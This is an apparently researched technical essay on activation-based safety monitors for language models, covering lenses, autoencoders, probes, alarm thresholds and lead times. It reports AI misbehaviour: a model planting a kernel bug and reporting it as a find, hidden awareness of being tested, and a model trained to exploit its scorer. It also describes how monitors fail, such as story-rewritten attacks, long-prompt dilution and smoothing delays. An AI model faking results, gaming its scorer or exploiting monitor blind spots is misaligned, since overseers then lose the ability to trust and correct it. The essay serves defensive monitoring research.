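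The most encouraging case for early warning comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed plans, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before any word in the model's text suggested deception. But the auditors already knew that the transcript showed misbehavior. An alarm based on "fake" would also need to avoid false positives, such as when a programmer asks for fake test data.

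### Sparse autoencoders

Both lenses describe an activation in words from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns a vocabulary of its own. It is a small network that converts an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In a standard version,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

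ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$, and the second penalises the sum of the numbers in the list, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length one. A feature is one of these directions together with the number $f_i$, which measures how strongly the direction is present. Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method, a transcoder, on the rabbit couplet.

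An autoencoder with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the earlier toy activation (2, 1) exactly with strengths 2 and 1, which sum to 3. One with a feature along (2, 1) can rebuild it just as well with a single strength of 2.24. The penalty is lower for the second, so if activations like this one are common in the training text, the autoencoder will tend to learn a separate feature for them. If they are rare, it may not, and whatever they represent will then be spread over other features or lost.

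Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or another language model guesses what the passages have in common. They can also multiply the feature's direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes, as Nainani and colleagues did in their test for planning. The label is a hypothesis, since a feature whose top passages are all contact pages might respond to phone numbers or to website footers. Researchers can check by counting how often the feature is active on new examples of each, and by suppressing or boosting it to see whether the output changes as the label implies.

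### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also compress and rebuild an activation, but their compressed form is English prose. They train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's usual vector, and it writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, sees only the explanation and has to produce the activation. Both train to minimise the reconstruction error:

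$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h_\ell}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h_\ell)}\left[\|h_\ell - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor and $z$ is the explanation. The two copies are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. The verbalizer learns to turn activations into summaries, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer more when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation. Reconstructions scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished systems, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

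This objective doesn't reward explanations for being true or even readable. A private code that the reconstructor could decipher would score just as well, and in some early runs without the summary stage, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. But in the finished systems, paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

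Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

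Another experiment avoids the objection that a vector built from a text full of mice simply promotes the word "mouse". A prompt asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering with the difference between the two versions, made odd answers more common, although the edit named no particular number. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt and on numerical details of the computation, and it didn't appear through Anthropic's public interface.

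One of their cases comes close to what a monitor needs. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, covering Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The explanations did give advance information about the output, but all five transcripts ended in a switch, so they don't show how often the explanations mention Russian, for example, when the answer stays in English.

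### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves well for that reason. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicion that Opus 4.6 had not put in writing. They took 50 random tokens from the response in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether any explanation referred to a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

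On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered away. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed level on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. I find the steering result stronger because it held even on evaluations where the model's output didn't mention being tested.

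A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations mentions a test, so the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects one. They also depend on how many tokens are sampled. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens and 63% with 1,000. Sampling also misses some cases. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage.

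### Invented explanations

The explanations contain many false statements. For the rabbit couplet, they quoted an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which the prompt didn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check claims about the input text and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly constant through training. Claims about the general theme were more often accurate than names or quotations. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but this effect is only weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true.

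These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. A claim that the model intends to give out a private number can't be checked this way, and the verbalizer, a capable language model, might infer the intention from the topic. For a monitor, the theme "contact details" may well be reliable, but the verbalizer may have made up whose number it is, which is the detail that matters.

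Explanations from natural language autoencoders can help an investigator. Researchers gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations from natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring system.

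### What could run at every token

The methods differ by several orders of magnitude in how much computation they need. The table shows the computation for one reading at one layer of a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights, vectors of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. We count one multiplication per weight for each token the model generates.

| Reading | Multiplications per token | Relative to the model's own work |
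|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, full vocabulary | 400 million | 5% |
| Jacobian lens, full vocabulary | 416 million | 5.2% |
| Jacobian lens, 30 chosen words | 120,000 | 0.0015% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 64,000 features | 256 million | 3.2% |
| Natural language autoencoder, 500-token explanation | 4 trillion | 500 times |

The third row requires so little compute because an operator can calculate each word's direction in advance and compare the activation with only those directions. The same works for a few chosen features of the sparse autoencoder above. Either method needs little enough compute to run at every token in a live service. A natural language autoencoder needs too much, because explaining every token of a 200-token answer would mean writing up to 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.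 The method is better suited to audits, where an investigator can choose which positions to explain and check a surprising explanation by other means.

The lens takes little compute, but that doesn't make it a working safeguard. Gurnee and colleagues propose using it to flag transcripts for review and don't claim it would be sufficient for monitoring. Neither they nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report testing their method as a live blocking system, with a fixed threshold, a false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and a count of harmful responses stopped.

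An audit could still suggest words or features to test. If explanations repeatedly included contact details a few tokens before a leaked phone number, an operator could monitor the matching words or features at every token. But choosing to monitor "phone" and "mobile" still means choosing a label, and testing that choice requires labelled responses, as training a probe does.

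## How does a probe become an alarm during generation?

Training a probe starts with responses that somebody has labelled harmful or harmless, but the finished probe scores every new token. It is difficult to train a probe to score individual tokens when each response has only one label. It is also difficult to decide from perhaps a thousand of those scores whether to raise an alarm and interrupt the response.

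### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one activation:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $w$ is a list of weights as long as the activation, and $b$ is a single number. The sum $w \cdot h_t + b$ is the probe's logit, which can take any value. The function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

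In the logit lens example, the toy activation at the token "at" is (2, 1). A probe with $w$ = (−1, 3) and $b$ = −2 gives it a logit of −2 + 3 − 2 = −1, or a probability of 0.27. If the next token's activation is (1, 2), the logit rises to −1 + 6 − 2 = 3 and the probability to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm sounds at that second token, before the model picks a third.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but does not change the language model. For each example, the loss (binary cross-entropy) is $-\ln p$ if the label is harmful and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is harmless. The score of 0.27 therefore gives a loss of 1.31 on a harmful example and 0.31 on a harmless one.

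### Collecting labelled exchanges

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may be only the topic. Ant Group's team designed the training data in *SingProbe Technical Report* to prevent this. One model wrote harmful prompts, and another wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects with much of the same vocabulary. The team then paired harmful prompts with refusals as well as harmful answers, so that the probe couldn't infer the response's label from the prompt. The equivalent for the phone probe would be to pair one question separately with the private number, the switchboard number and a refusal.

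Language models did most of the labelling. The team took public safety datasets, translated their labels into its own categories, and had a language model check each one. Where the label and the check disagreed, several models labelled the example again, and the team discarded it if the models couldn't agree on whether it was harmful. This removes noise, but also borderline cases, where a live monitor may make most of its mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of their dataset didn't improve the probe.

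A probe can be trained on a small number of examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, only 41 of which were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The researchers also collected hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and had cybersecurity experts label them.

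### Choosing layers

The three teams chose different layers. Kramár and colleagues read one layer, halfway through the model. SingProbe reads three, one each from the early, middle and late parts. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of every layer into one long vector. When they used fewer layers, more attacks succeeded. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set succeeded.

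The Sing Team found a smaller benefit from using more layers. Going from one layer to three raised SingProbe's AUROC for harmful responses from 0.9648 to 0.9677, and neither five nor eight layers added much. AUROC for false statements rose more, from 0.7750 to 0.7963. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cunningham and colleagues, who counted successful attacks at a fixed, strict threshold, where a small change in ranking can matter a lot. AUROC averages over all thresholds. SingProbe also includes a small attention block, so it isn't a linear probe. The version for Ling-3.0-flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, has about 5 million parameters.

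Reading every layer needs little extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 188,416 weights and needs one multiplication for each. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 20,000 times as many multiplications. Extra layers are harder to handle during training, because their activations have to be stored or recomputed. Kramár and colleagues could save one layer's activations to disk and reuse them for many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of memory.

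A probe can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder as input instead of raw activations. Kramár and colleagues cite Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) as one of several attempts to improve probes this way.

### One label for a whole response

The available labels usually describe complete responses, but the probe has to score incomplete ones. Suppose the training data contains two answers that begin "You can reach her at". One continues with a private mobile number and is labeled harmful, while the other continues with the switchboard number and is labeled harmless. The activations at "at" are identical in both, so the probe must give them the same score. If training counts every token equally, the loss is lowest when that score is 0.5.

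Cunningham and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 on an ambiguous opening as a fault, since the opening words are harmless. But 0.5 is also the share of training responses with this opening that turned out harmful, so it estimates the future risk that Kavumba and colleagues defined. An operator who wants early warnings might prefer that score, but one who blocks a response at the first alarm has good reason not to, because a probe that scores 0.5 on every ambiguous opening will interrupt many good answers or need a very high threshold. The training method therefore affects whether the probe forecasts harm or detects harm already in the text.

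Kavumba and colleagues labeled prefixes for StreamGuard directly, by sampling continuations. The Sing Team reports that the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, another guard model, did much the same. Doing this for every prefix of every training response takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues and the Sing Team both looked for ways to train on whole-response labels.

### The recipe in Constitutional Classifiers++

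Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. First, they average the probe's logits over a sliding window of $M$ = 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \left( w \cdot h_{t-k} + b \right)$$

The monitor averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't make a whole response look harmful. It starts scoring at the sixteenth token, when the first window is full. A shorter response gets one average over all its tokens.

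Second, they weight the loss towards the positions with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} a_t \, \text{BCE}\left(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\right), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t / T)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar{z}_{s} / T)}$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from above, $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, and $T$ is a temperature, set to 1. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on fewer positions, and a very high one makes all positions count equally.

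Suppose a response has only three scored positions, with averages of −4, −2 and 3. Their weights are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992.

| Label of the response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.06 | 3.03 |

If the response is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe for its low scores on the opening. Softmax weights largely remove that penalty because the probe scored the third position high. If the response is harmless, that high score is a false alarm, and softmax weights nearly triple the penalty for it. This asymmetry suits a blocking system, where an alarm at any position cuts off everything after it.

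Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through, either change alone improved it, and the combination did best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. Training on the highest score so far resembles live blocking even more closely, but it did worse, possibly because the probe then learns from only one position in each response.

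McKenzie and colleagues used a similar softmax in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, it pools the token scores into one score for the whole sequence. The newer recipe instead uses the softmax to weight the losses during training, and the probe still produces a separate score at every token.

### SingProbe's variant

The softmax weights depend on the probe's own scores, and at the start of training those scores are close to random. They still have to add up to 1, so in a harmful response the position that happens to score highest gets the most weight. If that position is the word "reach", training pushes the score for "reach" up, which gives it still more weight in the next round. The Sing Team raises this objection to the recipe and adds a factor that switches the weighting on gradually:

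$$a_t = \text{softmax}_t\left(\frac{\beta \, p_t}{T}\right), \qquad \beta = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{std}(p)}{\tau}, 0, 1\right)$$

$\text{std}(p)$ is the standard deviation of the probe's probabilities over the tokens in the training batch, $\tau$ is a constant, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. While the probabilities are similar, $\beta$ is near 0 and every token counts about equally. Once they differ enough, $\beta$ reaches 1 and the weighting applies in full.

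The weights also use probabilities instead of logits. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most $e^{1/T}$ times the smallest, which is only about 2.7 times at a temperature of $T = 1$. A team that wants weights as concentrated as those in the table above has to choose a much lower temperature.

The Sing Team compared four training methods on the same model, data and probe architecture. "Equal weights" is ordinary training. The team reimplemented the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss and Kelp, a monitor from Alibaba. The first column of results shows the average F1 over eight datasets of complete responses. The other two show the average AUROC over three datasets whose labels mark where harmful content begins. Response AUROC uses each response's highest score, and token AUROC compares every token's score with that token's label.

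| Training method | F1, complete responses | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.8535 | 0.9739 | 0.9228 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 0.8652 | 0.9875 | 0.9478 |
| Kelp | 0.8630 | 0.9912 | 0.9193 |
| SingProbe | 0.8728 | 0.9887 | 0.9481 |

Weighting the loss clearly beats using equal weights, by about 0.025 in token AUROC. The gain from introducing the weighting gradually is much less certain. SingProbe beats the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss by only 0.0003 in token AUROC, and it was slightly behind on the larger of the team's own two benchmarks.

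Token AUROC also counts every token before the onset as harmless, so it penalises a probe that anticipates a private number and gives "You can reach her at" a high score. The metric therefore favours detection over forecasting, as both weighted losses do. However, the Sing Team found in a separate test that scores on harmless openings still rise with the risk of what follows.

### Smoothing the live score

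Once the probe is running, a threshold on each raw score would let a single odd token stop a response, so operators smooth the scores. A sliding window needs the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues instead use an exponential moving average when the probe is live, which needs only the previous average:

$$s_t = \alpha x_t + (1 - \alpha) s_{t-1}, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the new score and $\alpha$ is its weight. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, a run of scores of 1 raises the average to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66, so with a threshold of 0.5 the second score triggers an alarm. A single 1 followed by zeros gives averages of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, which stay below that threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it takes seven consecutive scores of 1 to trigger an alarm.

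Smoothing delays the alarm. Take a 16-token window of logits that are −4 before the harmful content and 4 from its first token on. The average first rises above zero at the ninth harmful token. If the model writes "555-0134" one character per token, the number is complete after eight tokens. This delay hardly matters for a long set of weapons instructions, but it lets the model output the whole phone number before the alarm. A monitor for short harmful content therefore needs less smoothing, and must keep false positives low through better scores or a higher threshold.

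The starting value also matters if the scores are logits, because an average that starts at a logit of 0 starts at a probability of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that averages logits this way with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and takes the highest average in the text as its final score.

### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that judge the user's prompt. They didn't test whether a probe could flag a response partway through, but they had to combine many token scores into one decision, as a generation monitor does. They made some very long prompts by surrounding requests from their coding and cyberattack data with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

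Averaging fails when a long prompt contains only a few harmful tokens, because the harmless tokens dominate the mean. If 20 harmful tokens have logits of 6 and 20 harmless ones have logits of −2, the mean is 2. With 900,000 harmless tokens instead of 20, the mean is −2 to three decimal places.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A small network first transforms each activation into a vector $y_j$. The probe then computes a value $v_j$, which serves as the logit, and a weight $a_j = \exp(q \cdot y_j)$, where $q$ is a learned vector. Its score is the average of the values, weighted by $a_j$. This weighting still doesn't help enough, because even if each harmful token in the example gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens together account for only about 2% of the total weight.

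Taking the single highest value avoids dilution, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

They adapted rolling windows from McKenzie and colleagues and ran ten sets of weights and values in parallel. The table shows how often each probe missed an attack or flagged a harmless prompt. All but the last probe were trained only on short prompts.

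| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Flagged harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The five probes perform fairly similarly on short attacks, so a team that tested only on short prompts could easily have picked one that misses nearly all long attacks. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but was 22 times as expensive. One layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes if each token's vector has 4,000 numbers at two bytes each.

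The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, it arrived at designs that take the highest value over the text, much like one the researchers had devised. Its final design did about as well as the ten-token windows. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, so the final design's success on long prompts is a little less surprising than that of the windows.

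Either kind of attention probe can run during generation. The ordinary one keeps two running totals, the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights, and updates both with each new token. The windowed one needs only the values and weights of the last ten tokens, plus the highest average so far.

### When the data changes

Live traffic can differ from training data in more ways than length. The probe with ten-token windows, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns. It missed only 2.41% of attacks that used published jailbreak techniques, but 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. A grading model checked that Gemini still gave a harmful answer to the rewritten attacks, so the rewriting hadn't made the requests harmless.

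No design was best on every kind of data. The linear probe scored by its highest moving average missed only 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks and 14.15% of the rewritten ones, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The ordinary attention probe was among the best on 12 public classification datasets, where training and test examples came from the same source, yet it missed nearly 88% of the long attacks. Good results on held-out examples from the same source are therefore little help in choosing which probe to deploy.

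The threshold for raising an alarm is chosen from data, so it may not work as well on different kinds of prompts. Kramár and colleagues tried to allow for this by setting thresholds on one kind of prompt and testing them on another. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts they used to set the threshold involved no coding, while those they used to test it involved only coding. An operator can't anticipate every change this way. Shire and Kim found that even an update to the language model can make a carefully chosen threshold unreliable.

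More varied training data helps against changes the developer has anticipated. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of people who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

### Setting the threshold

A false alarm rate that looks tiny for one token can be large for a response. If a probe has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each token, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless response of 1,000 tokens is

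$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a probe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% over 200 tokens and 63% over 10,000. A probe from Kramár and colleagues that sums the highest values from 20 parallel heads flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts and 82.14% of harmless long ones.

Real token scores aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, and smoothing makes their scores even more correlated, so false alarms tend to cluster. One harmless response might trigger 20 of them and the next 50 responses none. For a given rate per token, clustering means that fewer responses have a false alarm than the formula predicts, but the per-token rate alone isn't enough to calculate how many fewer.

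The better method is to set the threshold on whole responses. The operator runs the monitor on a large set of harmless conversations, records the highest score in each, and picks the threshold that only the desired share of these scores exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, 10,000 conversations produce only ten false alarms, so the estimate could easily be off by a third. The conversations should also be as long as those in live traffic, because shorter ones would make the threshold too low.

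The harmless responses used to test a monitor should also be as difficult to classify as those it will see in use. SingProbe flagged only 0.01% of Ling-3.0-flash's responses to five sets of mostly maths, programming and general questions, but few of those responses could have looked harmful to any monitor. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For a monitor of private phone numbers, the hard negatives are answers that give a switchboard number, and a test without them would make the monitor look far better than it is.

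The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging hard negatives. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weighting, the same design flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%, and 69.61% of the rewritten ones.

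The weights of 50 and 5 apply to the rates of false alarms and missed attacks, not to individual errors. Harmless prompts are far more common than attacks, so a single missed attack can count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm.

### When harm is rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls when harm is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its roughly 1,090 alarms are correct, or about 8%.

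Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision, the share of alarms that are correct, only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to 47%. When harm is this rare, nearly all the improvement in precision has to come from fewer false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. The Sing Team had Ling-3.0-flash answer the prompts in XSTest, which includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous, and few of the answers were unsafe. SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream both had 98.73% accuracy, but their F1 scores were 0.54 and 0.26. The comparison is rough because each monitor was scored against the majority vote of three others, so the correct labels differed slightly between the two.

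Requiring several signals to agree can reduce false alarms. SingProbe-Med, Ant Group's extension for medical answers, computes four scores at every token and combines them by a fixed rule. An alarm requires the first score to indicate that the answer is making a claim with medical consequences. It also requires either a high overall risk score, or a moderate one together with an indication from one of the other two scores that an error is imminent or has just appeared. A rule for phone numbers might likewise require one probe to detect contact details and another to detect that they belong to a private person.

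Adding the first condition to the overall risk score raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853. With the threshold set to allow a false positive rate of up to 10%, the combined score caught 51.70% of the responses with medical errors, and 92.34% of its alarms were correct. With a limit of 1%, it caught 11.98% of them, and 96.77% of its alarms were correct.

Those last percentages are high because errors were common in the test set. If the false positive rates were near their limits, about 70% of the test responses must have contained an error. If only 1% of responses contained errors, about 11% of alarms would be correct at the stricter setting and about 5% at the looser one.

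An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if it triggers a closer check instead of a refusal. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues have their live probe pass suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

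## How early can an alarm come?

Lowering the alarm threshold makes a monitor stop responses sooner, but it also makes it stop more harmless ones. The severity of this trade-off depends on how much the opening of an answer determines the rest. It also depends on what the monitor has learned, because one that only recognises harmful requests can appear to predict harmful answers.

Lead time is the number of tokens from the alarm to the onset. In "You can reach her at 555-0134", with one token for each character of the number, the onset is the first digit. An alarm at "reach" comes three tokens before it, so the lead time is 3. An alarm at the last digit comes seven tokens after it, so the lead time is −7. The earliest possible alarm comes at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

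### Why even a perfect forecast is a probability

Future risk is the average harm of everything the model might write next. If the judge calls each completed response harmful or harmless, this average is the probability that the response will be judged harmful. Researchers estimate it from a few sampled continuations, or rollouts. Suppose that of eight rollouts from "You can reach her at", three give the woman's private mobile number, four give the switchboard number, and one breaks off and refuses. The estimated risk is 3/8, or 0.375. With only eight rollouts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.76. A prefix with a true risk of 0.12 would produce eight harmless rollouts 36% of the time.

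Harmful and harmless rollouts can start from the same activations, so even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the model could calculate the exact probability of harm but not predict whether a particular rollout would be harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes 16 real cases, each consisting of a query and the opening of a response, in which three to five of eight rollouts were unsafe.

Waiting for the next token removes some of the uncertainty. The table splits the risk of 0.375 by next token. The risks are made up, as are the probabilities, which come from the earlier example.

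| Next token after "at" | Probability | Risk once the model has written it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| "her" | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Start of a phone number | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |

The contributions always add up to the current risk, which here is 0.375. An operator who stops every response at "at" prevents all the harmful ones, but only 37.5% of the alarms are correct. If the operator instead waits one token and stops only the responses whose risk is then above 0.5, 74% of the alarms are correct, and they cover 79% of the harmful responses. After that wait, however, the runs that went straight to a digit have already begun the number. The monitor has to catch the other 21% of harmful responses later.

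So an earlier alarm costs precision even when the monitor is perfect, unless the model is already almost certain to write something harmful.

### SingProbe's scores on harmless openings

SingProbe's training favours detecting harm that is already in the text, but its scores also contain some information about what comes next. To test this, the Sing Team collected 500 pairs of a query and a response opening, 350 from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones, with every opening annotated as harmless. The team recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each opening, then had Ling-3.0-flash write eight continuations of each. A separate guard model judged the 4,000 completed responses.

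About 12% of the openings were unsafe. The rate rose with the score, from about 2% among the lowest-scoring openings to 14%, 16% and 20% in the upper groups and 43% in the highest.

*SingProbe Technical Report* points out that the score can't be a reaction to harm in the continuation, which the model hadn't written yet. It could, however, be a reaction to harm in the opening that the annotation missed. At a rate of 0.43, an operator who stopped every response in the highest group would have been wrong 57% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how many tokens passed before the harm began, because the judge gave each completed response a single label.

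The bigger question is how much of the trend comes from the requests. Some requests get a harmful answer from a given model far more often than others, so a score based only on the requests, not the openings, could produce the same rising rates.

The simplest version of this explanation, that the score only separated the unsafe examples from the safe ones, can't be right. Even if all the unsafe responses came from the 350 unsafe examples, the average rate among those would be only about 17%, and the group the score picked out had a rate of 43%. A score that ranked the requests by how readily Ling-3.0-flash answers them could still have picked out that group.

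A better test would be to sample many openings for the same query, score each one, and check whether higher-scoring openings led to harm more often. The Sing Team's experiment on pruning branches comes close, but it scored each branch after 64 new tokens, which may already have contained the harm.

### A harmful request or a planned harmful answer?

A probe that detects only harmful requests works like a prompt filter. It raises alarms even when the model is about to refuse, and it misses harmful answers to innocent questions. But in most safety datasets, harmful answers follow harmful requests, so the probe will seem to predict the answers with the longest possible lead time.

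In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained small probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probes separated harmful prompts from benign ones with up to 99% accuracy before the model generated any output. They labelled the prompts, not the answers. They also found that the signal persists when the model complies with a harmful request, which they see as a failure to act on something the model has recognised. If the signal is present whether the model refuses or complies, an operator can't use it to predict which will happen.

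Even as a detector of requests, such a probe may do worse than its accuracy suggests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise. They say people adopted these probes because the probes did well on data like their training data, and people assumed the probes had learned to tell harmful content from harmless content. This fits Karne's finding that monitors reading activations on the prompt mostly catch requests the model refuses anyway.

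Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, split the forecast in two. Their system, SafeSwitch, has one probe for whether the request is harmful and another for whether the model will comply, and it multiplies the results:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

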